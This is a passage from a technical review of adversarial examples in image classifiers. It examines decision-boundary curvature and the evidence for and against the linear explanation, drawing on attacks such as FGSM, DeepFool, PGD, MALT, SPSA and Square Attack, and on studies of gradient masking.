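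Paiton and colleagues used two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, and trained each once in the ordinary way and once on adversarial examples. They tested the networks on 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, ten from each class. The search found all 50 directions for every image. For the two ResNet-50 networks, they report accuracy at different perturbation lengths for each of the first ten directions. Dividing these accuracies by the accuracy on unaltered images shows how many of the 100 images change label within a given Euclidean length.

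| Perturbation length | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

In the ordinary network, the nearest boundary is typically a little more than 0.1 away. This distance is less than half of one 8-bit step per pixel when spread over the whole image. The usual maximum-norm limit of 8/255 allows a perturbation of length 1.7, about 17 times as far, so an FGSM example of that size usually lies well beyond the nearest boundary. A network could respond almost linearly up to the first change of label and quite non-linearly over the rest of the path.

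The distances grew slowly from one direction to the next, with most of the growth in the first few. If all the logits were exactly linear, nine flat boundaries would separate the correct class from the other nine classes. A precise search could then find at most nine perpendicular directions that change the label, apart from small effects of the limits on pixel values. An imprecise search could find more by approaching a flat boundary at an angle. But if 50 perpendicular directions all reached the same flat boundary at distance d, its nearest point would be at most d/√50 away, about a seventh of d. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary in these directions is only slightly further away than at its nearest point, so it must bend around the image in at least some directions.

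The bend can be sharp. If a boundary at distance D curves around the image like part of a circle, and a perpendicular direction reaches it at distance 2D, the circle's radius is 2.5D, several thousand times smaller than the theorem on random noise requires. Yet a boundary could curve closely around an image in ten dimensions while the √n rule for noise stayed roughly correct. Random noise typically needs a length of about 4.4 for its component within a given ten-dimensional subspace of a CIFAR-sized input to reach 0.25, and about 5.5 to reach a flat boundary at distance 0.1.

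To see what happens between the 50 directions, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of them for each image and measured the distance to the boundary along each combination. These distances also increased smoothly as the combinations included more directions. In a minority of cases the boundary was much further away between two directions than along either of them, and this was less common after adversarial training. They counted only the samples that reached the boundary before any pixel left its valid range. In some subspaces, these were as few as 40% of the samples for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. Excluding the rest probably makes the boundary look closer than it is, because a sample with a more distant boundary is more likely to leave the valid range first.

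Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples occupy large continuous regions, which contradicts Szegedy and colleagues' proposal that they lie in isolated pockets. They also reject the idea that sharp spikes in the boundary cause adversarial examples. The fifty directions examined are under 2% of the 3,072 available, but isolated pockets would be unlikely to produce distances that change so smoothly from one direction to the next.

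On MNIST, the boundary was nearby in far fewer directions. A perturbation of length 2 changed the label of about 98% of the digits in the first direction, but only 5% in the tenth. For more than 95% of the digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions. Paiton and colleagues attribute the difficulty of finding more to the fact that most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so many perturbations would push them outside the valid range. Conclusions about the number of directions in which the boundary is nearby may therefore not transfer between these two datasets.

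### Measuring the curvature directly

Paiton and colleagues also calculated the principal curvatures at boundary points, using 50 of the CIFAR-10 images and ten directions for each. The calculation needs second derivatives, which a ReLU network lacks where it bends. Its boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. The researchers therefore trained versions of ResNet-50 with ELUs, a smooth alternative to ReLUs. The change had little effect on accuracy. Strictly speaking, the curvature results apply only to these smooth networks, and they list non-smooth units as a subject for future work.

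In their convention, positive curvature means that the boundary bends towards the image, and negative curvature means that it bends away. Every boundary point they examined had positive curvature in some directions and negative curvature in others. In the ordinary network, the mean curvature near adversarial examples tended to be negative. The boundary was more strongly curved between an image and its adversarial examples than between two test images. It was also more strongly curved within the subspaces of nearby adversarial directions than within random subspaces, which a map with a random second axis would not show.

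Adversarial training made the boundary flatter in both random and adversarial subspaces, though the effect was smaller in the random ones, and it mattered much more than the choice of architecture. Paiton and colleagues repeated the curvature analysis on the WideResNet with ten images and found largely the same pattern. The result agrees with Sotoudeh and Thakur's counts of linear pieces, although the two methods measure different things. Both results count against a simple reading of the linear explanation, in which making a network less linear should make it more robust. They are compatible with the version in which vulnerability depends on the size of the gradient, because a network can become both flatter and less sensitive.

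Earlier researchers had linked curvature to vulnerability, but Paiton and colleagues argue that the published formulas for curvature are wrong. They tested the formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature should equal 1/radius. A formula that Poole and colleagues used in 2016 had an average error of 0.1 on a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, and 0.2 in five. These errors equal 1/(dimensions × radius), which is the error that would result if the formula gave every true curvature correctly but added one spurious zero for the direction perpendicular to the boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, such an error would be about 0.03% of the true value.

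A formula in Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis had much larger errors, above 100,000 in one test. As printed, it differs from Poole and colleagues' formula only in not scaling the gradient to length one before removing its direction. If the thesis's code did scale the gradient, its measurements would be as accurate as those from Poole and colleagues' formula. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier studies may have calculated the right curvature for the cases those studies examined, and their own measurements support the earlier finding that more strongly curved boundaries go with greater vulnerability.

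## Search methods that assume a linear response

If a network's logits changed in proportion to the perturbation all the way to the nearest change of label, the gradients at the original image would give the smallest adversarial perturbation without a search. Several attacks assume such a linear response for at least part of their calculation. Some researchers have cited the success of these attacks as evidence for the linear explanation. The strength of this evidence depends on how heavily each method relies on the linear approximation.

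### One gradient, one step

FGSM relies on the approximation most heavily, because it computes a single gradient and never updates it. Goodfellow and colleagues reported these results in 2014:

| Classifier | Data | ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

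Softmax regression is a linear classifier, here with one logit for each of the ten digits. The preprocessed CIFAR-10 pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, and each value changed by about 0.1, or a fifth of that. Rotating an input by a small angle towards the gradient also reliably produced adversarial examples.

FGSM succeeds whenever the margin is negative at distance ε, even if the margin does not fall linearly along the way. For the curved margin 2 − 0.5t + 0.02t² from the earlier example, the first-order prediction after a step of length 10 is −3, and the true margin is −1. The attack works even though the margin has fallen only 60% as far as predicted. This weakens Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that the success of methods that need so little computation is evidence that linearity causes adversarial examples.

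A step of length ε changes the label if the margin, which starts at m, falls at an average rate of more than m/ε along the step. If the step is four times as long as a linear response would need to change the label, the average rate only has to exceed a quarter of the initial rate. A label change is therefore stronger evidence for linearity when the step is barely longer than this predicted threshold. The 2014 steps were probably much longer. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) estimated the distance to the nearest boundary for two other MNIST networks. The distance averaged 0.04 and 0.10 of the largest pixel value in the maximum norm, compared with the ε of 0.25 in the table.

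FGSM's success is better evidence against small, scattered pockets of errors than for a linear response, because a step of fixed length would rarely end inside such a pocket. It also shows that the gradient at the original input still gives a useful direction at distance ε, but this is a much weaker property than a response proportional to the size of the perturbation.

A failed step is also hard to interpret. The margin may be too large for the chosen ε, or FGSM may have chosen a poor direction. With more than two classes, FGSM is not the best attack even on a linear classifier, because the loss gradient mixes the directions towards all the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities. But a long enough FGSM step always changes a linear classifier's answer. The weighted average rate at which the wrong classes gain on the correct one is positive, so at least one of them must eventually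 overtake it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets, FGSM could not fool the network on every image even at very large ε. Unless limits on the pixel values stopped the attack, the logits must have responded non-linearly on the remaining images. We can't infer much about small perturbations from this, though, since nobody disputes that networks are non-linear over large distances.

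### Linearise, step and repeat

DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, also trusts the linear approximation, but checks the result after each step. For two classes with a score f, it moves the input by

r = −f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖².

DeepFool steps to the nearest point where the first-order prediction of f is zero. If the label has not changed there, it computes a new gradient and takes another step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that this is Newton's method for solving f = 0.

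With more classes, let ℓ be the network's original answer. DeepFool then repeats four steps:

1. For every other class i, compute the logit gap z_ℓ − zᵢ and the gradient difference vᵢ = ∇zᵢ − ∇z_ℓ.
2. Divide each gap by the length of its gradient difference, which gives the predicted distance to the boundary with that class.
3. Move straight to the nearest predicted boundary, along vᵢ.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise start again from the new point.

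Because the steps often end exactly on the boundary, DeepFool makes the total perturbation 2% longer at the end.

DeepFool needs only one step on a linear classifier, and it needed fewer than three in experiments on six networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The small number of steps rules out severe bending on the way to the boundary, but not a moderate bend, because Newton's method is also fast on curves. For example, if the margin is 2 − 0.5t + 0.02t², the first step goes to t = 4 and the second to about 4.94. The true threshold is 5, so the extra 2% that DeepFool adds is enough to cross it. With a quadratic bend of this kind, two steps are enough even if the true threshold is 30% further away than first predicted. Comparing the length of the first step with that of the whole perturbation would be more informative than counting steps.

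The number of steps also doesn't indicate how close the boundary is in directions away from the path. For the earlier example, the margin 2 − 0.5t − 0.25tu, DeepFool moves along t and reaches the boundary at distance 4 in a single step, although another boundary point is only 2.8 away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method is greedy and may miss the shortest perturbation, but the perturbations it found were slightly shorter than those from the much slower optimisation method of 2013.

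They also compared DeepFool with FGSM. The table gives average perturbation sizes relative to the size of the image in the same norm.

| Network | DeepFool, Euclidean | FGSM, Euclidean | DeepFool, maximum | FGSM, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
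| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – | – |

Some of the difference may come from how the perturbation sizes were chosen, rather than from using only one gradient. DeepFool stops at each image's own threshold, whereas FGSM used one ε for the whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of images. If the thresholds followed an exponential distribution, this ε would be 2.3 times the average threshold even for a perfectly linear two-class classifier. The measured ratios in the maximum norm are between 1.9 and 3.0, so they are not clear evidence of non-linearity.

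Comparing Euclidean lengths puts FGSM at a further disadvantage, because a step that changes every pixel by the same amount must be about 25% longer than a step along a typical gradient to have the same effect. That would raise the expected ratio to about 2.9, but the ratios on ImageNet are 13 and 25. Either the logits of many photographs stop responding linearly before the label changes, or the loss gradient is a poor direction because it mixes a thousand classes.

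### One perturbation for many pictures

A linear two-class classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so the worst perturbation for one picture is, up to its sign, the worst for all of them. Deep networks have something similar called a universal perturbation, a single pattern that changes the label of most pictures when added to them. The original search method went through a set of pictures and repeatedly computed the worst direction from the geometry of the decision boundary.

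Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, replaced this search with a calculation based on the linear approximation. They chose a hidden layer and used its Jacobian J(x), the table of derivatives of all the layer's outputs with respect to all the pixels. To first order, a perturbation δ changes the layer's output by J(x)δ. They looked for the δ that maximises the total change over a batch of pictures,

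‖J(x₁)δ‖^q + … + ‖J(x_N)δ‖^q,

with the largest pixel change held fixed. They used q = 10 for most experiments, with the norm of the same order. The solution is a generalised singular vector of the stacked Jacobians, the direction that this large matrix stretches most. For 64 pictures and an early layer of VGG-19, the matrix would fill about 30 terabytes. Khrulkov and Oseledets avoided storing it by using the power method, which only has to multiply vectors by the matrix and its transpose.

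Suppose, for simplicity, that the layer has a single output, so that each picture has one gradient gⱼ, and that both norms are Euclidean. The method then finds the direction δ of length one that maximises the sum of (gⱼ·δ)². If all the gradients are the same, the answer is their common direction. If they are perpendicular and equally long, the sum is at most what one picture would contribute along its own gradient. A universal perturbation therefore exists to the extent that different pictures share gradient directions. They can share them even if the response does not stay linear as each picture moves along δ.

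The best perturbations computed from 64 ImageNet pictures, with a maximum change of 10 on the 0–255 scale, changed the label of 60% of 50,000 test pictures for VGG-19, 52% for VGG-16 and 44% for ResNet-50. Sixteen pictures were enough to reach 56% on VGG-19. According to Khrulkov and Oseledets, the original method needed about 3,000 pictures for similar rates. Some perturbations fooled a different network more often than the perturbation computed for that network did.

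The size of the predicted change was a poor guide to how often a perturbation fooled the network. In VGG-16, the perturbation from a layer with a singular value of 1,166 fooled the network on 52% of pictures, and the one from a layer with a value of 6,283 did so on 50%, though this comparison is rough because layers have different output scales. Khrulkov and Oseledets say that VGG-19 generally has larger singular values than VGG-16, which would fit its higher fooling rate, but VGG-19's values are smaller in all four layers for which they list both. Their calculation also stops at a hidden layer and does not predict the logits. They considered it reasonable to expect that a large disturbance in the hidden layer would change the label. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) extends the method to perturbations that change only a limited number of pixels.

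### Backpropagating as if the network were linear

The linear explanation also implies that a perturbation made for one network should work on others, if separately trained networks all resemble the same linear classifier. Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested whether perturbations transfer better when the network they are made for is more linear. They removed the ReLUs from the last two blocks of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, retrained it briefly to recover accuracy, and used its gradients to attack other networks.

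They then found that they could leave the network unchanged and modify only the backward pass. An ordinary backward pass lets the derivative through a ReLU if the unit is active and replaces it with zero otherwise. Linear backpropagation computes the logits and the loss as usual, but lets every derivative through in the later layers, as if their ReLUs were not there. In residual networks, where each block adds its result to its own input, it also rescales the derivative through each modified block so that the shortcut around the block keeps its usual share. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images on which attacks succeeded at ε = 0.03, using gradients from VGG-19 or its modified versions.

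| Gradient used | Steps | VGG-19 itself | Wide ResNet | ResNeXt | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One | 66.7 | 39.5 | 42.4 | 39.9 |
| ReLUs removed, no retraining | One | 45.0 | 28.7 | 31.0 | 27.4 |
| ReLUs removed, best retraining | One | 82.3 | 55.4 | 57.6 | 55.5 |
| Linear backpropagation | One | 92.5 | 55.6 | 59.7 | 55.8 |
| Ordinary | Many | 99.96 | 64.3 | 64.8 | 61.9 |
| Linear backpropagation | Many | 100 | 91.6 | 92.1 | 89.9 |

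On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as the source and ε = 0.05, linear backpropagation raised the average success rate of the many-step attack on five other networks from 38.6% to 75.5%. Guo and colleagues called the linear account of transfer "partially verified", which is appropriate because they modified only the later layers. They also noted that removing more ReLUs does not always help, because a source network that classifies poorly has gradients unlike those of the networks it is used to attack.

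The results for VGG-19 itself are evidence against a linear response at this distance. If the logits were linear up to ε = 0.03, a step along the signs of the true gradient would give the largest possible increase in the mixture of logits that the loss gradient follows. Linear backpropagation starts from the same mixture, so it could beat the true gradient only through small effects of having ten classes. But it raised the one-step success rate from 66.7% to 92.5%. The many-step attack with ordinary gradients did better still, so the gradient at the original image must become outdated well before ε = 0.03 for many images.

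A possible reason is that a ReLU that is inactive at the original image adds nothing to the true gradient but may become active a short way along the path. Linear backpropagation includes its weights from the start. Guo and colleagues compare the method to a known technique for attacking networks with uninformative derivatives, which replaces those derivatives with an approximation in the backward pass. If this is right, the scores follow a roughly linear trend over the length of an attack, and the exact gradient at one point is a noisy estimate of that trend. The method may therefore help for reasons largely unrelated to transfer. *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports, from theory and experiments, that linear backpropagation can also make attacks and network training converge faster than ordinary backpropagation at the same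 settings.

### Choosing which wrong class to aim for

MALT, which Melamed and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the linear approximation for a smaller task. An attack is often more effective if it aims at one particular wrong class, but ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for each picture, and a full attack on every one would take too long. AutoAttack, the standard collection of attacks for measuring robustness, aims at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. MALT instead ranks classes by their predicted distance,

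(z_ℓ − zᵢ) / ‖∇z_ℓ − ∇zᵢ‖.

The numerator is how far class i is behind, and the denominator is how fast it can gain. If class B is 2 behind and gains at a rate of 0.5, its boundary is 4 away. If class C is 3 behind but gains at a rate of 1, its boundary is 3 away, so it is the better target.

For a linear classifier this ranking is exactly right, because the ratio equals the distance to the boundary between the two classes, so the class with the smallest ratio is the easiest to reach. The lemma in the MALT paper applies to Euclidean perturbations, but the benchmark limits the maximum norm of the perturbation. By the dual-norm rule, the correct divisor would then be the sum of the absolute values of the gradient difference's entries instead of its Euclidean norm. This would change the order of the classes only if the ratio between these two norms differs enough from class to class.

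DeepFool computes the same distances, but does so again at every step. MALT computes them once, for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, and then attacks the best nine with APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. Melamed and colleagues counted the passes through the network that each attack needs if no part of it stops early:

| Attack | Backward passes | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
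| AutoAttack: APGD without a target class | 100 | 100 |
| AutoAttack: APGD on nine classes | 900 | 900 |
| AutoAttack: FAB, a search for the smallest perturbation, on nine classes | 900 | 1,827 |
| AutoAttack: Square, a search without gradients | 0 | 5,000 |
| AutoAttack, total | 1,900 | 7,827 |
| MALT: ranking | 100 | 0 |
| MALT: APGD on nine classes | 900 | 900 |
| MALT, total | 1,000 | 900 |

AutoAttack needs 9,727 passes in total and MALT needs 1,900. In timed runs, MALT was about five times faster on ImageNet and 3.4 to 3.9 times faster on CIFAR-100, where more images drop out before AutoAttack reaches its slowest parts. The saving comes from leaving out AutoAttack's other attacks, more than half of it from Square. The ranking adds 100 passes to the 1,800 that APGD on nine classes already needs, but it lets MALT leave out those attacks without losing any successes. On all nine networks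 tested, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did.

MALT also fooled the networks on a few more images than AutoAttack did. It lowered robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, by an extra 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points on ImageNet and by up to 0.07 points on CIFAR-100. The benchmark uses 5,000 ImageNet images and 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, so the difference is one to three images per ImageNet network and at most seven per CIFAR-100 network. In two ImageNet examples, the successful target classes had only the 18th and 52nd highest logits, so AutoAttack never targeted them. Because APGD is partly random, Melamed and colleagues ran MALT five times on CIFAR-100 and compared the best result with AutoAttack figures from the public leaderboard. To exclude successes due to chance, they counted an extra image only if the successful class was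 outside the nine that AutoAttack targets.

### How much linearity MALT needs

MALT's total number of successes is weak evidence for linearity, because the attack would work equally well on a network with non-linear responses, as long as they didn't change the ranking too much. If every boundary were 25% further away than predicted, for example, the order of the classes would be the same. The attack also tries nine classes, so the best one doesn't have to come first, and after the ranking, APGD recomputes the gradient at each of its 100 steps. A comparison of rankings on one ImageNet network is more informative. Successful attacks were much more concentrated on the first-ranked class when MALT ranked the classes than when APGD ranked them by their logits. The gradients at the original picture evidently contain information about which boundary is closest.

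Melamed and colleagues support the method with a theorem that extends their earlier work on two-layer networks whose training inputs lie in a subspace with s of the n input dimensions. It concerns the part of the gradient perpendicular to that subspace. For any perpendicular perturbation of length up to R, this part changes by at most

20LR ( √(ln(k/δ)/(n − s)) + ln(1/δ)/k )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where k is the number of hidden units and L limits how quickly the slope of the activation function can change. A second theorem shows that this part of the gradient has a length of at least about β, the smallest slope of the activation function. If R is much smaller than √n, the relative change goes to zero as n grows, so long as s is not too close to n and k grows at least in proportion to n − s.

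The guarantee is too weak to be useful at the sizes of real images. Suppose L = 1, δ = 1%, s is a tenth of n, and there are as many hidden units as inputs. The bounds on the change are then about 2.3 for CIFAR-100 and 1.35 for ImageNet, at the usual perturbation lengths of 1.7 and 6.1. Both exceed the guaranteed length of the gradient, which is at most about 1 if the activation's slope never exceeds 1. The actual change could be much smaller, but the theorem does not show this. The theorem also excludes ordinary ReLUs, because it requires a smooth activation function whose slope never gets close to zero. It applies to networks with a single output, whereas MALT has to compare many classes.

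The measurements are on real classifiers. Melamed and colleagues divided a path from each test image into 100 steps and computed

α = ‖∇N(x) − ∇N(x + v)‖ / ‖∇N(x)‖,

the relative change in the gradient after a displacement v. They did this for a Swin-L network on ImageNet and a wide residual network on CIFAR-100. In random directions, α stayed very small. Along the gradient, each step changed the gradient little, but the changes accumulated, and α became larger and varied widely between images.

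The step along the gradient was also shorter than an FGSM step, because Melamed and colleagues scaled the gradient so that its largest entry was ε, whereas FGSM moves every pixel by ε. If the gradient's entries are roughly Gaussian, the step was about 27% as long as an FGSM step for CIFAR-100 and 22% for ImageNet. The random steps were as long as FGSM's. The gradient therefore changed more along the harmful direction than along random ones, even though the step was only about a quarter as long.

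The average α was almost the same on both datasets, although ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many dimensions. Melamed and colleagues took this as support for near-linearity, reasoning that α should decrease, or at least not increase, with dimension. But their formal definition requires α to shrink towards zero, not stay constant. The comparison also used only two networks, with different architectures, so it cannot separate the effect of dimension from that of architecture.

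They also plotted the logits between several images and their adversarial examples, next to the straight lines predicted by the gradients at the original images. The curves followed the lines closely. The logits looked less linear for one of the images that AutoAttack had failed on, and Melamed and colleagues suspect that this is typical of images that are hard to attack. That would fit the earlier calculation, in which a given bend shifts the threshold more when the starting margin is large. All these networks had been trained for robustness, which flattened the boundaries in Paiton and colleagues' measurements, so ordinary networks may be less linear at the same distances.

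A later attack takes a different approach to the choice of class. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, introduced the Probability Margin Attack, which maximises the highest wrong-class probability minus the probability of the correct class. The gradient of this difference is

p_y × (gradient of the ordinary loss) + p_max × (gradient of the log-probability of the leading wrong class),

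where p_y and p_max are the two probabilities. While the network is still confident in the correct label, the first term dominates and the search can move towards several classes at once. As a wrong class catches up, the second term grows and the search concentrates on that class. The attack thus needs no prediction from the original picture about which boundary is nearest. On leading robust networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Xie and colleagues found it stronger than the other individual attacks they tested. The baselines they list do not include MALT, so these results do not settle which of the two is stronger. The methods are also compatible, because MALT's ranking could supply the target classes for an attack that uses the new loss.

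## Search methods for a response that bends

A single long step is the best attack on a linear two-class classifier, but it can fail in several ways if the margin is a non-linear function of the input.

The margin curves used earlier show how. With the margin 2 − 0.5t + 0.02t², a step of length 25 overshoots the range of wrong labels and brings the margin back to 2. With a bend of 0.05t², the margin levels off before it reaches zero, so no step length in that direction changes the label. With the margin 2 − 0.5t − 0.25tu and a perturbation of Euclidean length at most 3, one step of length 3 along the gradient leaves the margin at 0.5. Six steps of length 0.5, each along a newly computed gradient, curve towards u and end 2.92 from the start with a margin of −0.13, so the label changes.

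### One step against many

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, compared the two approaches on Inception v3, an ImageNet network with ordinary training. Both attacks pushed each picture towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. One took a single step of size ε, and the other took several steps, each changing every pixel by 1 on the 0–255 scale. The network's accuracy on unaltered pictures was about 78%.

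| ε (0–255 scale) | Accuracy, one step | Accuracy, many steps | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.8% | 23.3% | 7.5 |
| 4 | 27.2% | 5.5% | 21.7 |
| 8 | 27.2% | 1.8% | 25.4 |
| 16 | 29.5% | 0.7% | 28.8 |

Part of the widening gap comes from the number of steps, which grew from two or three at ε = 2 to 20 at ε = 16. But the one-step results alone also suggest a bend, because accuracy rose by 2.3 points when the step was lengthened from 4 to 16. If all logits were linear, a picture that lost its correct label on a straight path could not regain it further out, apart from small effects of the limits on pixel values. Some of the rise could come from pictures that the network had misclassified to begin with.

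The same researchers had tested FGSM over a wider range of ε in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). Even the smallest ε halved Inception v3's accuracy. Accuracy then stayed at about the same level up to ε = 32 and fell slowly to almost zero at ε = 128, where people can no longer recognise the pictures either. Below ε = 48, repeated FGSM steps lowered accuracy more than a single step did, but raising ε further did not make them more effective.

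An attack's success depends on what it tries to increase as well as on how often it recomputes the gradient. In a test with 1,000 pictures at ε = 16, the error rate was 65% for FGSM, 78% for repeated FGSM steps, and 100%, after rounding, for repeated steps towards the least likely class.

Some of the extra success was specific to the network under attack. Of the FGSM examples that fooled one Inception v3, 56% also fooled a second copy trained from different random weights, compared with 46% for repeated FGSM steps and 13% for repeated steps towards the least likely class. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to one network's weights. That would fit a response in which networks share a broad trend but differ in the smaller bends. However, across all examples, including those that failed on the first network, the second network's error rate was almost the same for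 FGSM (52%) and repeated FGSM steps (51%). In Guo and colleagues' later experiments on CIFAR-10, many-step attacks transferred better than one-step attacks, so the pattern is not general.

### Random starts and many separate maxima

PGD became the standard attack after *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used it to train and test networks. The paper's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after seven PGD steps and 45.8% after 20.

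A random start can help the search avoid a poor region around the original picture, and several starts can lead to different maxima of the loss. On an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, FGSM left an accuracy of 95.6%. PGD with 40 steps reduced it to 93.2% from one start and to 90.4% with the best of 20 starts. With 100 steps, the figures were 91.8% and 89.3%. Some of the gain from extra steps may come from being able to move pixels farther rather than from bending. Forty steps of 0.01, the size that Mądry and colleagues used, can move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the allowed range is 0.6 wide, so a pixel that starts near one end cannot reach the other.

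Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around individual images. The final losses were almost equal, but the end points lay far apart, with angles close to 90° between them. This is strong evidence against a linear response over the whole allowed range, because a linear loss would have a single highest corner and every run would end there. Between two end points, the loss dipped but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some adversarial perturbations had a negative inner product with the original gradient, so a first-order approximation predicted that they would lower the loss. Adversarial perturbations correlated less with that gradient as ε grew. At smaller ε, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to find examples close to those of PGD.

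Because the final losses were so similar, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would find much better maxima. They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could still exist.

### Choosing the step size and the loss

PGD's settings also affect whether it comes close to the worst case. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many of its failures to a fixed step size and an unsuitable loss.

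A good step size depends on how far each gradient remains useful, which differs between networks, so APGD, Croce and Hein's version of PGD, adjusts the step size during the search. It begins with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the allowed range. With a budget of 100 steps, it checks progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check increased the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far. Each step also includes a quarter of the previous movement, which keeps some of the earlier direction when the gradient changes.

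The usual loss, cross-entropy, causes a separate problem. Its gradient is

−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where p_y is the probability of the correct class and the sum runs over the wrong classes. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, all the coefficients are close to zero, and rounding can make the computed gradient exactly zero. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can cause this without moving the decision boundary at all. Croce and Hein found almost only zeros in the gradients of one CIFAR-10 network, from a 2019 paper by Atzmon and colleagues. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD much more effective.

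The margin does not saturate in this way, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein removed this dependence with the difference of logits ratio (DLR),

−(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the DLR is −2/4 = −0.5, and multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it unchanged. They tested 43 networks trained for robustness in the maximum norm. With cross-entropy, PGD with momentum, at its most successful fixed step size, reduced average accuracy to 54.84%, and APGD reduced it to 54.00%. With the DLR, the averages were 50.47% and 48.53%, so changing the loss made more difference than adapting the step size.

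Second derivatives could reveal some bends in advance. For the margin 2 − 0.5t − 0.25tu, the mixed second derivative of −0.25 shows that moving along u makes movement along t more effective. A quadratic approximation is exact here and gives the nearest boundary point, 2.73 away. For an ImageNet picture, the full table of second derivatives would have about 22.7 billion entries for each logit. Multiplying that table by a single vector takes much less computation than finding every entry. But inside each linear region of a ReLU network, the logits' second derivatives are zero, so they can't reveal the switches that make the response bend.

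### When gradients do not lead to adversarial examples

Rounding that turns a gradient into zeros is an example of gradient masking. Masking matters for the dispute about linearity because an attack can fail when the network's response is hard for it to follow, even if the decision boundary is close to the input.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR machine-learning conference that had been presented, without proof, as resistant to an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly. When a defence contained an operation without a useful derivative, they approximated it on the backward pass, a technique that Guo and colleagues later compared with their own. When a defence made random changes,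 they averaged the gradient over many draws.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reached similar conclusions with an attack called SPSA that uses no derivatives. It chooses a random list v of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel, and estimates the gradient as

v · [f(x + δv) − f(x − δv)] / (2δ).

The attack averages many such estimates before each step. Unlike a derivative, which describes an infinitely small change, this formula measures a finite one. If a margin falls like a staircase, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, but a comparison across several stairs still shows the overall slope. Uesato and colleagues' attacks reduced the accuracy of one ImageNet defence at ε = 2/255 to 0%, from 75% in its original evaluation. They also reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10, from 75% to below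 10% at ε = 8/255.

SPSA should have no advantage over PGD if the gradients are useful. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that its strongest network was 64.9% accurate under SPSA and 61.1% accurate under PGD. The two attacks reached similar margins, and SPSA did better than PGD on relatively few images.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) searches without estimating a gradient. The search starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted by +ε or −ε in every colour channel. It then picks a square at a random position, shifts all its pixels by +ε or −ε from their original values, with one random sign per colour channel, and keeps the result only if the margin falls. The squares shrink as the search continues. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose these extreme values because successful perturbations under the maximum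 norm usually change nearly every pixel by the full ε. A linear response would produce this pattern, but so would any loss that curves upwards as each pixel changes.

### Combining attacks and checking for masking

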